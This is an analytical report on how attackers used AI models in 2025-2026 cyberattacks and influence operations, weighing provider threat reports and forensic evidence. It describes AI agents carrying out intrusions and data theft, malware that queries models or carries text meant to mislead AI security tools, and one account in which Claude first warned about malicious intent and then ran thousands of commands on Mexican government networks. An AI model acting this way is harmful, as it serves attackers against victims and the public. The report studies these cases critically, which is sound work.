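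This last case has better outside support than most. The security company Volexity had been following the same group, and The Stack quotes its conclusion that the group was using language models. Volexity based this conclusion on the attacks themselves, including their pace, their variety and some nonsensical choices.

### Four groups in 2026

A year later, Anthropic published cases in which agents did much more of the work. CyberScoop covered them in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, without any outside assessment of the claims.

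GTG-20006 has the clearest link to earlier reporting. Anthropic thinks it is Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. It targeted government, military and diplomatic staff in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, as well as companies that make drones and drone parts. The group used Claude to research the targets, set up phishing sites, run commands on victims' systems and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

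The group took email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. It stole the complete development software for a vision system from one drone company, then spent several days working out how the product was built and who supplied the parts. It also broke into at least three hotel Wi-Fi suppliers to reach particular guests, and copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

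Anthropic argues that the group's automatic rebuilding of detected malware shifts the burden, "at least in theory", onto defenders, who used to slow attackers down by publishing a new detection. Anthropic does not say how often the rebuilt malware succeeded against real victims, so the case shows that attackers have automated the rebuilding but not how much they gain from it.

Anthropic uses the label GTG-50014 for several operators it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment. They mostly looked for exposed passwords and access keys. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for exposed keys. Once inside a victim's systems, the operators often gave Claude a general goal and let it work out how those systems fitted together.

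Their largest thefts went through suppliers. One affiliate breached a company that provides software to other businesses and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The stolen data included session tokens of more than 40 organisations. These tokens let a holder use an account without its password, and agents copied over 2,100 sets of them in about 34 hours. In a separate break-in, the attackers went from one stolen key to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

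Two hundred customers lost data because they shared a supplier, so the figure reflects the supplier's position as well as anything Claude contributed. Anthropic also gives no times for similar thefts without AI, and attackers with a working key can be quick even without it.

GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group, targeted roughly fifty organisations and looked for unknown flaws in security products and network devices. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and the operators confirmed several flaws in one major security product by testing them in their own lab. The group also broke into an education technology company and a retailer, and obtained citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. It scanned foreign governments widely, but Anthropic says that all the victims were in China when the group's members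 worked on intrusions by hand.

Two of the operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. CyberScoop's summary credits the search for flaws to two undergraduates, but Anthropic describes a larger group that included them.

GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers in spring 2026. With Claude's help, the hacktivist developed an exploit for a previously undocumented WordPress flaw and used it successfully on at least four websites. The hacktivist also stole about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, from another victim, a platform for managing political campaigns.

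The hacktivist also built a search engine that combined this stolen data with tens of millions of records from older breaches. Visitors to its dark-web sites could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement. One person could therefore do lasting harm to many others after the intrusions ended, and much of the work was ordinary software engineering.

| Group | Actor | AI role | Human role | Data taken |
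|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 | One criminal | Found ways in, worked inside networks, sorted data, drafted ransom notes | Supplied preferred methods and goals, directed the operation | Medical, financial, personal and defence records |
| GTG-1002 | Suspected Chinese state group | Did 80 to 90 per cent of tactical work, by Anthropic's estimate | Built the framework, chose targets, approved major steps | Passwords, system settings and internal data from a few victims |
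| GTG-20006 | Suspected Russian state group | Ran phishing and parts of intrusions, rebuilt malware, sorted data | Chose targets, revised the workflows | Email, drone technology, more than 300,000 identity records |
| GTG-50014 | Several suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Explored victims' systems, wrote scripts, extracted data | Set general goals, made money from the data | Over a terabyte from one firm; data of about 200 customers of another |
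| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group, including two students | Looked for flaws, wrote exploits, mapped targets, helped in intrusions | Built workflows, used the results, took part in intrusions | Student and citizen records |
| GTG-50029 | One hacktivist | Scouted targets, reviewed code, helped write exploits and a search engine | Chose political targets, assigned tasks to agents | 12 to 26 gigabytes, including party donor and member records |

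The target counts are hard to compare. Anthropic's count of more than 20 organisations for GTG-20006 includes some that the group had only scouted or planned to attack, although CyberScoop wrote that the campaign "hit" them all. For GTG-50029, Anthropic separates targets from break-ins, and the hacktivist broke into at least a third of the targets. GTG-1002 broke into only a handful of about 30. This difference does not show that AI attackers became more successful, since a party's website and a large technology company are very different targets.

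### Has AI removed the skill gap?

In October 2025 OpenAI concluded that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. In September 2026 Anthropic said that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". In its view, states and lone criminals now differ mainly in their aims.

The eleven months between the two reports probably explain some of the difference. Klein has described how quickly misuse of Claude changed during 2025. In March, attackers were copying text from a chatbot to write malware and phishing messages. After Claude Code came out, they used it to write programs faster, and by September GTG-1002 was using agents to carry out intrusions. The models also became more capable over this period.

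But the two companies had already disagreed in 2025, and the passage of time cannot explain that disagreement. In August of that year, only two months before OpenAI's conclusion, Anthropic wrote that people with few technical skills were using AI for complex operations that would once have required years of training.

How attackers used the models seems to matter more in explaining why OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports differ. The operators in OpenAI's cases asked ChatGPT for pieces of code and text and did the rest elsewhere, while many operators in Anthropic's cases let an agent run commands on the victim's systems. A provider sees much more of the harm when its agent carries out the intrusion than when it receives only requests for code. From those requests, it will tend to conclude that the model made attackers slightly more efficient, even if the code later contributes to a serious attack.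 The reports may therefore overstate the difference between what the two companies' models could do.

According to Anthropic, the attackers in the 2026 intrusions used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and it found no malicious cyber activity on its more powerful Fable and Mythos models. Agents with good scaffolds could evidently do a lot of damage without the newest and strongest models. The cases are therefore little evidence of what attackers could do with the strongest models of late 2026 if safeguards failed.

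Selection probably explains some of the contrast as well. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026, and the cases it chose to publish are a small part of its enforcement work. OpenAI also selected its cases, and its February and June 2026 reports covered scams, online harassment and influence operations but no intrusions, so they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's. A random sample of either company's cyber cases would make it possible to distinguish a general trend from a few exceptional attackers, but neither has published one.

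Anthropic's evidence is stronger that AI reduces the work attackers must do than that it removes their need for skill. GTG-20006 was apparently an experienced state group, and the GTG-10007 students were training for careers in security. The hacktivist behind GTG-50029 built custom tools, but Anthropic does not say what this person could do before using Claude. Even the criminal in GTG-2002 gave Claude a file of preferred methods, which suggests some prior knowledge.

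The ShinyHunters cases support the claim better, because those operators often did not understand the systems they were stealing from and relied on Claude to make sense of them. But the operator who searched the Android apps also exposed one of their own servers and several passwords, so AI had not made that operator good at hiding their activity.

A provider's records are better evidence that a model saved someone work than that it gave them new skills, because the records begin when the person starts using the model and seldom reveal what they could do before.

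## Attack traces recovered from victims, servers and malware

Investigators who respond to a break-in rarely have the attacker's conversations with a model. They work from logs on the victim's systems, malware, and sometimes the attacker's own server. These traces usually reveal less about the model's role than a provider's records do, but they can include evidence that no single provider has. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* describes a platform that coordinated reconnaissance, exploitation and reporting across Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek. Anthropic could have seen only Claude's share, but the investigators found all three models and learned what the operator had obtained, including government and health records from a district of Beijing.

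Some attackers run models where no provider can watch them, so forensic traces may be the only evidence. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that Google suspects a China-linked group of running an open-weight model inside cloud systems the group had broken into.

Google has both kinds of evidence because it provides Gemini and owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for victims. Its regular reports on attackers' use of AI draw on both.

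### Signs of AI use

The best evidence is a copy of the agent's working files. Attackers sometimes leave their own servers open to the internet, exposing the instructions they gave an agent, the notes it kept and transcripts of its sessions. CloudSEK, a security company, found one that anyone could browse without a password. It held well over a hundred thousand files, including agent transcripts, a folder for each target, and stolen data. Investigators can use transcripts to work out which steps a person ordered and which the agent chose.

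Most finds are less complete. In April 2026, The DFIR Report (2026), a publication by incident investigators, described an exposed server used for large-scale harvesting of access keys, with keys for AI services the largest category. The operator had Claude Code, but iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* quotes a member of the DFIR Report team who thought Claude had helped with the engineering while separate software did the scanning and exploitation. The investigators did not have the operator's prompts. An attacker with an AI tool on their server therefore probably used AI, but may have used it only for programming.

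Investigators can also mistake a security test for an attack, because both may use the same software against the same kind of system, and the only difference may be whether the owner gave permission. Cairn, for example, is a framework that coordinates agents to break into a target. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) identified more than 20 of its open control panels as likely malicious, but a considerable number of apparently legitimate security tests were open to view in the same way.

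Code style is a weaker sign. Models tend to explain the code they write, while people who write malware seldom do. *Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts* (Trent, 2026) considers such explanations an increasingly reliable sign of an autonomous agent. Its main example is JadePuffer, an operation that the security company Sysdig documented in mid-2026 and that many have called the first fully agentic ransomware case. Comments in the recovered code explained why the agent was prioritizing certain databases.

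Comments like these are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but a person could have asked a chatbot for it and run it by hand. The JadePuffer comments are more informative because they are about particular targets, which suggests the model had information about the victim's systems. As more programmers write ordinary software with AI, AI-written code in malware will become weaker evidence of how an attack was run.

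Speed by itself is the least reliable sign of an AI agent, as the dispute over GTG-1002 showed. A quick and sensible response to something unexpected is better evidence, because a script can handle only the errors its author foresaw. An agent can read an unfamiliar error message and try something else within seconds.

Malware that contacts a model is the clearest evidence that AI is involved, because its code includes the connection to the model and often the prompt, which shows what the author wanted the model to do. Analysts still need evidence from a victim to find out whether the malware worked.

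### Malware that queries a model

Google's November 2025 report listed five malware families with AI features and said Google had observed three of them in operations. One of the three contained text meant to mislead AI security tools but did not query a model. The other two are the report's only cases of attackers using malware that queries a model.

PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation. Google found the Russian state group APT28 using it against Ukraine in June 2025. The program was disguised as an image generator, but it also prompted a Qwen model for commands to collect documents and information about the computer. It ran the commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers.

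PROMPTSTEAL's requests to the AI model were fixed in advance, so its author could have written the commands into the program instead. The model may have made the malware's behaviour more variable, but it did not let the attackers steal anything that conventional malware could not.

The other program, QUIETVAULT, stole access tokens from software developers and then used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more secrets. This could mislead an AI provider, because the requests would come from the victim's machine and perhaps the victim's own account.

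Google classed the PROMPTFLUX malware as experimental. Its author designed it to have Gemini rewrite its code, every hour in one version, but had disabled its self-update function. Google found that the malware could not yet compromise a device or network, and disabled the assets connected with it.

In May 2026 Google described a more flexible program, PROMPTSPY, which runs on Android phones. It sends a Gemini model a goal and a description of the screen, and the model returns instructions about where to tap or swipe. ESET, the security company that first identified PROMPTSPY, had reported a narrow use of the model, to keep the malicious app running. Google concluded that the design could serve other goals. PROMPTSPY is closer to an agent than PROMPTSTEAL is, because the model's next instruction depends on what is happening on the phone. Google reported no victims and found no apps containing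 the malware in its app store.

All the programs that call an outside service would lose the functions that depend on the model if the provider blocked their access.

### PromptLock, the ransomware that came from a university

PromptLock, which ESET announced in August 2025 as the first ransomware powered by AI, was a prototype built by researchers at New York University. It had a language model write scripts that searched a computer, copied files and encrypted them. The researchers had uploaded it to a public malware-scanning service during testing. ESET had samples of the program but no evidence of an attack.

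The researchers tested whether a language model could carry out a ransomware attack without a person directing each stage. Their program contained instructions for an open-weight model instead of finished attack code, and the model wrote new code for each machine it encountered. In a controlled environment that represented a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, the model was able to survey the systems, pick out valuable files, produce working code to steal or encrypt them, and write a ransom note that referred to what it had found.

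The study showed that such an attack was technically feasible with 2025 models. It did not test whether the attack would get past a company's defenders, or whether criminals would prefer it to the ransomware they already had.

ESET correctly described what PromptLock's code could do and said in its announcement that the malware appeared to be a proof of concept or unfinished work. But analysts cannot tell from a sample alone who wrote a program or whether criminals use it. By November, Google listed PromptLock as an experimental proof of concept. It was a laboratory experiment, so counting it as an attack overstates the number of AI-enabled ransomware attacks.

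### A zero-day exploit with a made-up score

In its May 2026 report, Google also described a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. Several criminal groups or individuals had been planning together to attack many systems at once. Their exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for administering computers, but it still required valid login details.

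Google had high confidence that a model had helped both to discover the flaw and to write the exploit, though most of its published evidence concerns the writing. The script was full of teaching-style explanations, followed a textbook format, and included an invented severity score. Such inventions are typical of language models, and a human expert would have little reason to add one.

The evidence that a model discovered the flaw is less direct. The flaw came from a mistaken assumption in the program's logic. Google argued that conventional scanning tools tend to miss such flaws because they mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of data, while language models can compare what a developer intended with what the code does. This makes it plausible that a model found the flaw, but a person could also have found it and then asked a model to write the script.

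Fortune (2026) reported that Google did not name the model but thought it was unlikely to be Gemini or Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Google did not name the suspects either. According to Fortune, Google disrupted the operation before it did any damage, but Google's own report said only that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. The case is therefore fairly good evidence that AI helped criminals prepare an attack, but it is not evidence of harm.

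The same report described a live operation in which a suspected Chinese-linked attacker used two agentic frameworks against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One framework kept a lasting record of the target's systems and chose the next tool to run. The other looked for weaknesses and checked whether they were real.

### Credential theft in under six hours

Google's September 2026 report described a financially motivated attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems in the second quarter of that year. From there, the attacker used a coding chatbot and written instructions to set up agents that scanned other organisations and collected their credentials. The agents compromised thousands of credentials and, according to CyberInsider, managed the scans and dealt with errors without continuous human input.

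In six hours, the attacker built the framework and launched the campaign, which is more impressive than running a fast scan in that time. But the attacker already had access to the first victim's cloud systems, so the six hours did not cover a complete intrusion. Google considered the case important because of its speed and independence, but said the techniques were not new.

Google also found a reconnaissance platform called "Recon" on an exposed server, where an agent's instructions, knowledge files and memory were visible. The platform later became a dashboard that organised and checked more than 23,800 stolen secrets. In a third case, a China-linked espionage group tried to design an agent for the early stages of an intrusion but did not succeed in building it. Cybersecurity Dive describes another China-linked espionage group that built an automated pipeline, using software that let it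 switch between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex.

John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said defenders could now assume that "all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". That is a sensible assumption for planning, but these traces cannot show how many attackers use AI or how much it helps most of them.

### exploit_agent

Two months later Google reported a cyberattack that its analysts believed was the first run from start to finish by AI. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains that the system, exploit_agent, compared widely used software before and after a security patch to infer which flaw the patch had fixed. It then drafted an exploit and ran it against targets that had not yet installed the update. Investigators found the system on an exposed server, along with data from victims.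 The targets included French media, entertainment and education websites.

The attribution to Russian speakers rests on comments in the code. Riley quotes one from a configuration file, an instruction to enter access keys there and "not in the chat". This sounds like a chatbot's advice to its user, so it may be another sign that a model wrote the code. If so, the comment would suggest that the user talked to the model in Russian, which is reasonable evidence of the user's language but poor evidence of nationality. Google did not name a group or a state.

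The code could show that exploit_agent was able to run unattended, and the victims' data shows that somebody broke into real systems, but investigators would need records of particular intrusions to establish that exploit_agent carried them out without a human. The server also held separate scripts for guessing passwords and keeping access to websites, so some of the data may have come from those. Otto does not report how many victims exploit_agent compromised without help. A person must also have set up the system and supplied its access keys, so "without a human" refers only to the intrusion.

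According to Riley, Google said in September that it had seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines in use. The announcement reversed that version of the statement. CyberInsider reports a narrower one, that Google had seen no such pipelines for discovering and exploiting zero-days. This could still be true, because exploit_agent worked on flaws that vendors had already patched.

Patched flaws may suit attackers better. A patch shows roughly where to look, and many organisations take days or weeks to install it. Riley describes two flaws in PaperCut's print management software that attackers had exploited as zero-days in late August. After the flaws were disclosed, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, the security company GreyNoise was tracking a campaign that probably relied on AI-written exploits and went on to hit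 hundreds of organisations. In one intrusion, the attacker took control of the network's central administrator account within minutes.

After vendors patched two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. According to Otto, most did not work and were probably AI-generated.

### The Mexican government breach

The largest independent case comes from Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up. According to Live Science, Gambit found that attackers used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Gambit said they took 195 million identities and tax records, and 15.5 million vehicle records. Mexico Business News' *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* reports that they exploited at least 20 security flaws.

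Gambit evidently had access to the attacker's prompts, which is unusual for an outside investigator. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* reproduces an account in which Claude first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic investigated the claims and banned the accounts. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), OpenAI also banned accounts belonging to the attacker, but said its tools had refused the requests that broke its rules. OpenAI's statement is compatible with Gambit's account if other requests, such as organising data, looked harmless.

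SC Media reports that Mexico's tax authority and national electoral institute both dismissed the breach that Gambit reported. The two agencies had a reason to play down a breach, and Gambit, as a young security company, had a reason to publicise one. The responses of Anthropic and OpenAI support the claim that somebody tried to use their models against the Mexican government, and Anthropic's suggests that the activity was serious. Neither response confirms how much data the attacker took.

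The figure of 195 million records is also not a reliable count of victims, because Mexico has only about 130 million people. The records could include companies, people who have died and duplicates.

Reports also differ on whether there was one attacker or a small group. This matters for judging how much the AI helped, because attacking nine agencies in about two and a half months would be much more remarkable for one person than for a team.

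### Three servers and three levels of AI use

In October 2026, TrendAI, Trend Micro's enterprise security business, published an analysis of three exposed servers used to attack organisations in Japan. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) summarises the cases. TrendAI had no evidence linking them to a single operator.

| Part played by AI | Period | What the investigators found |
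|---|---|---|
| A platform with 44 agents automated the workflow from reconnaissance to reporting | A short period in October 2026 | Tests of weaknesses at 19 or more organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan |
| A model helped a human operator to plan and to develop tools | 24 days in August and September 2026 | Theft of land and business records, Windows credentials and email data through a server with a default password |
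| A model helped only to write scripts and tools | January to October 2026 | At least six campaigns against network devices and business servers |

TrendAI inferred the first platform's autonomy partly from its output. Every target had a report in the same format and an index of evidence, unlike the notes a person might make during an attack. Conventional software can also produce uniform reports, but together with the agents themselves, these reports are good evidence of automation.

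The operation that used the most AI was not clearly the most harmful. Its agents checked 19 organisations for weaknesses, which is not the same as breaking into them. A person with a model's help carried out the clearest theft. In the third case, an experienced operator kept campaigns going for most of the year with AI in only a minor role.

In a July 2026 case, an operator who used DeepSeek failed with his autonomous attacks but succeeded with the ones he carried out manually. One operator's results are not enough to tell whether the model, its scaffold or the choice of targets caused the failures, but they show that an attacker who has an autonomous system may still do better without it.

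In November, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) described further campaigns in which autonomous agents automated intrusions across several platforms. Dekel and Fakterman, who work for Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, found that the agents relied on standard tools but left distinctive traces.

All these companies sell protection against the attacks they describe. Palo Alto Networks lists its products above the Unit 42 article. On the day Google announced exploit_agent, it also published Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes a Gemini-based defence product. The companies therefore have a reason to describe attacks as new and urgent. Their statements that attacks use old methods deserve more weight, because such statements do less to sell new products.

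### Familiar weaknesses, tried in bulk

The investigators describe the attackers' methods in quite similar terms. TrendAI concluded that for all the extra labour AI provides, "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire* argues that autonomous attack frameworks get in through persistence and the number of attempts, and do not need novel exploits. Amazon's threat intelligence team reported that a Russian-speaking attacker used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries, a case Mexico Business News also describes.

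Estimates of uplift distinguish between skill and scale. Most of the traces suggest that AI increases scale by raising the number of attempts. They provide less evidence about whether it gives attackers the skill to defeat good defences.

There are some signs of change on the harder problems too, such as the criminals' zero-day in May. Otto also reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. That count covers attacks of all kinds, so it does not show that AI found the flaws.

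The traces often contain errors, such as the invented severity score and the exploits that did not work. Attackers have also made mistakes in how they used the models. In 2025 an Iranian state group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign. Several of the operators described above left their servers publicly accessible.

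The frameworks are also noisy, and Google thinks the trail left by unrestricted agents makes them easier to detect for now. But investigators are likely to find noisy, careless attackers more often than quiet ones, so the traces probably exaggerate how noisy and careless AI-assisted attackers are as a whole. A skilled group that used a model only for planning and ran the intrusion by hand might leave no sign of AI.

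## Influence operations observed in use

An influence operation has to publish its content, so investigators can search for text that operators generated with a model, see where it appeared and check how many people viewed it. The evidence on audiences is therefore fairly good, but there is much less evidence on whether the content changed anyone's mind.

### Who does what

In the operations that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2026, models helped with each stage, from planning to reporting, in at least one case, but few operators used them for every stage.

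People usually set the political line. Anthropic found that the operators of a Kenyan campaign, which produced posts in batches of fifty, had decided on their messages before they turned to Claude. They wanted many posts that looked like spontaneous opinion. According to OpenAI, the user behind "No Bell", a Russian operation aimed at African readers, worked from edits and detailed feedback that the user attributed to a manager. In a network linked to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK, a committee approved the content.

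Operators asked models for personas as well as text. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes China-linked accounts that posed as Americans and as Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The same users asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage their interactions on several platforms.

Writing was the easiest stage to automate. The Bangladeshi operator's program used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories with little supervision.

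Operators have a reason to exaggerate their results to the people who pay them. Dashboards on a commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters counted likes and views, which ran into the millions for one official. The platform also let users set how many artificial views a target should receive, so a client reading the figures could not have told real views from artificial ones.

### Seventy news sites with few readers

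Anthropic traced a commercial operation it calls GTG-54002 to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The operators used Claude to write for about 70 invented news sites, each with a matching account on X. More than 250 other fake accounts commented on the posts. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, for audiences on six continents.

Some articles were original, and others were rewritten from real journalism. The operators' software requested each article in a fixed format, ready for publication, and signed it with the name of an invented reporter. Claude rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different audiences and added politics to stories that had none. The operators designed the articles to raise the sites' search rankings.

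The network supported different political sides in different places, which suggests that it worked for whoever paid. The best evidence about a client relates to the Democratic Republic of Congo. On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about the country's conflict with Rwanda within three minutes of one another, and their coverage typically supported the Congolese government. Anthropic says the network focused heavily on the country, although only 318 articles, less than 4 per cent of the total, were about it. The network's first followers are stronger evidence, because most were fake personas tied to the country. Anthropic could not identify the customers and found no evidence that a government directed the work.

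Most of the articles drew little visible engagement, and Anthropic found no sign that they spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts. Anthropic says it disrupted the operation before the network could build a real audience. But the operators registered the sites in mid-2025, and Anthropic's report covers accounts it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the network probably had at least four months to find readers. That is not long for a new publication, but an operation with seventy attempts might have had one success by then.

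An agency can make money from a network like this even if nobody reads what it publishes, as long as the client pays for output. C. Shawn Eib of Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, said in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer such services. In another example, Anthropic linked the Malaysian platform to a technology company in Istanbul, which had built a system to manage about a thousand fake accounts and tailor messages to each of Malaysia's 222 constituencies.

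### A radio station in Bangui

The influence operation GTG-04001 had a real audience. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to prepare daily content for Radio Lengo Songo. According to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station in 2017. A tip from the project led Anthropic to the account.

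The operator chose the topics and supplied pro-Russian and anti-French talking points. Claude turned them into scripts, briefings, graphics and posts, which the station presented as the work of local journalists. Telegram channels and other local outlets also carried the material.

Claude also did some of the station's personnel work. It drafted job descriptions and a three-strike dismissal process, and recommended which employees to keep after the operator scored their articles. When Claude pointed out that the scores rewarded political loyalty, the operator kept the criteria but gave them neutral names. The operator also wanted Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke action by the security forces. Claude refused, and the operator then attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

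The operation reached its audience through a station that had been on the air for years before the operator used Claude, and listeners would probably have heard much the same message without Claude. Anthropic gives no audience figures, so it is unclear whether Claude's scripts gained or lost listeners. The case does show that one person with a model can do a lot of a newsroom's writing and office work.

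### The Breakout Scale

Anthropic and OpenAI rate the reach of these operations on a scale from one to six. Nimmo proposed the scale in *The Breakout Scale* (2020) because researchers can rarely measure changes in opinion while an operation is running, but they can track whether its messages spread beyond the community and platform where the operators first placed them.

| Category | How far the message gets | One of Nimmo's examples |
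|---|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform | A Polish campaign that produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and died within hours |
| Two | It reaches new communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading further | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
| Three | It reaches new communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before news organisations covered it |
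| Four | Mainstream media repeat or report it | An invented story about the 2022 World Cup that Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | A celebrity or leading politician amplifies it | A claim about Google's search results that Donald Trump repeated in 2016 |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | The 2016 leak of Democratic Party emails, after which senior officials resigned |

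Anthropic put GTG-54002 in Category Two because its content appeared on websites and X but went no further. It put GTG-04001 in Category Four because its content was on the radio every day and other local outlets carried it. The first rating fits Nimmo's definition well. The second fits less well, because Category Four is meant for messages that spread beyond social media, and these messages began on a station the operation already used. The coverage by other outlets fits the definition better than the radio broadcasts do.

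A higher category does not always mean a larger audience. OpenAI placed No Bell at the low end of Category Four because African news sites had published some of its articles. One of its Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers, and three others had almost none. OpenAI placed the Russian content farm "Fish Food" in Category Three, although one of its tweets had over 150,000 views.

Nimmo acknowledges that the scale measures potential impact. In May 2016 a Russian troll operation organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged people to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen people came to one and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt. The operation still counts as Category Six because of the call to bring guns. Nimmo defends this approach as a warning system, since investigators who found such a plan in advance would have to treat it as urgent.

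Providers also apply the categories loosely. Anthropic rated the Bangladeshi operation Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms. Under Nimmo's definitions it belongs in Category Two, because Anthropic found no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond the channels that posted them.

Private deception scores very low on the scale. The MEK-linked network had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to Claude. The operators used the messages to compile psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Anthropic rated this Category Two, although being identified as a government opponent in Iran can be dangerous. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that seek wide exposure,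 and proposes a framework that also covers individual conversations with AI and gradual integration into communities.

Other frameworks use different terms for impact, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators*. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) sets a stricter standard, arguing that influence means a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened without the operation. This standard seems right in principle, but none of the cases in the providers' reports meets it.

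### China's "cyber special operations"

ChatGPT had refused to help the user linked to Chinese law enforcement with a campaign against Sanae Takaichi. The same user also asked it to polish status reports on a much larger programme. The reports mentioned 300 operators in one province and equivalent teams elsewhere. They described more than 100 tactics and activity on over 300 foreign platforms. OpenAI could not verify all of this, but it matched several claims to material online, including a rare hashtag.

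The campaign against Takaichi seems to have failed. Videos with the hashtag had single-digit views on YouTube, and the most popular image OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. OpenAI probably saw only part of the campaign, because the user wrote that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days.

The user's own figures for one unit also show that most posts received little attention. The unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them, or less than 0.3 per cent, had over 300 shares or comments. The figure is fairly credible because the user was reporting to superiors and had no obvious reason to understate the results.

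Harassment of particular people may have worked better, since it needs to reach only one person to do harm. According to the reports, operators spread a false obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, filed thousands of complaints to get another critic's X account restricted, and posed as American immigration officials to intimidate a dissident in the United States. OpenAI found an obituary from the right month and confirmed that X had restricted the critic's account, but could not confirm why. The user also wrote that some targets had become less active online or given up.

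Several operators used more than one model. The Chinese teams reportedly tried DeepSeek and Qwen, and the No Bell user asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Gemini. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, that tried to make videos with other companies' tools. These operators seem to have chosen each model for convenience, and there is no sign that using several models won them a larger audience.

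### The same batch, with 57 views or 150,000

Fish Food is an unusually direct test of what determines reach. Its main user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

OpenAI concluded that the follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. Followers may not explain the whole gap, because the two tweets were worded differently and the more popular one had over three times as many views per follower. But they are by far the simplest explanation for most of a gap that large.

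OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) exposed the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community whose index of countries' sovereignty favoured Russia. The operators used ChatGPT to write promotional posts, most of which got few views. The institute's articles did not come from OpenAI's models. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked, the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere, sometimes crediting the wrong author.

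The operation's infrastructure was elaborate, and the operators could have reused it. Jessica Brandt's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, treats it as a sign of progress in AI-assisted influence operations. The article's introduction says ChatGPT helped build the institute, including its papers and index, but OpenAI found that the operators used ChatGPT only to promote them. The case is therefore stronger evidence of the operators' ambition than of AI making them more capable.

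The highest-rated operation used AI even less for its public content. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) described "Dark Clark", a Russian operation in Latin America. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), it was the first operation rated Category Five that OpenAI had disrupted.

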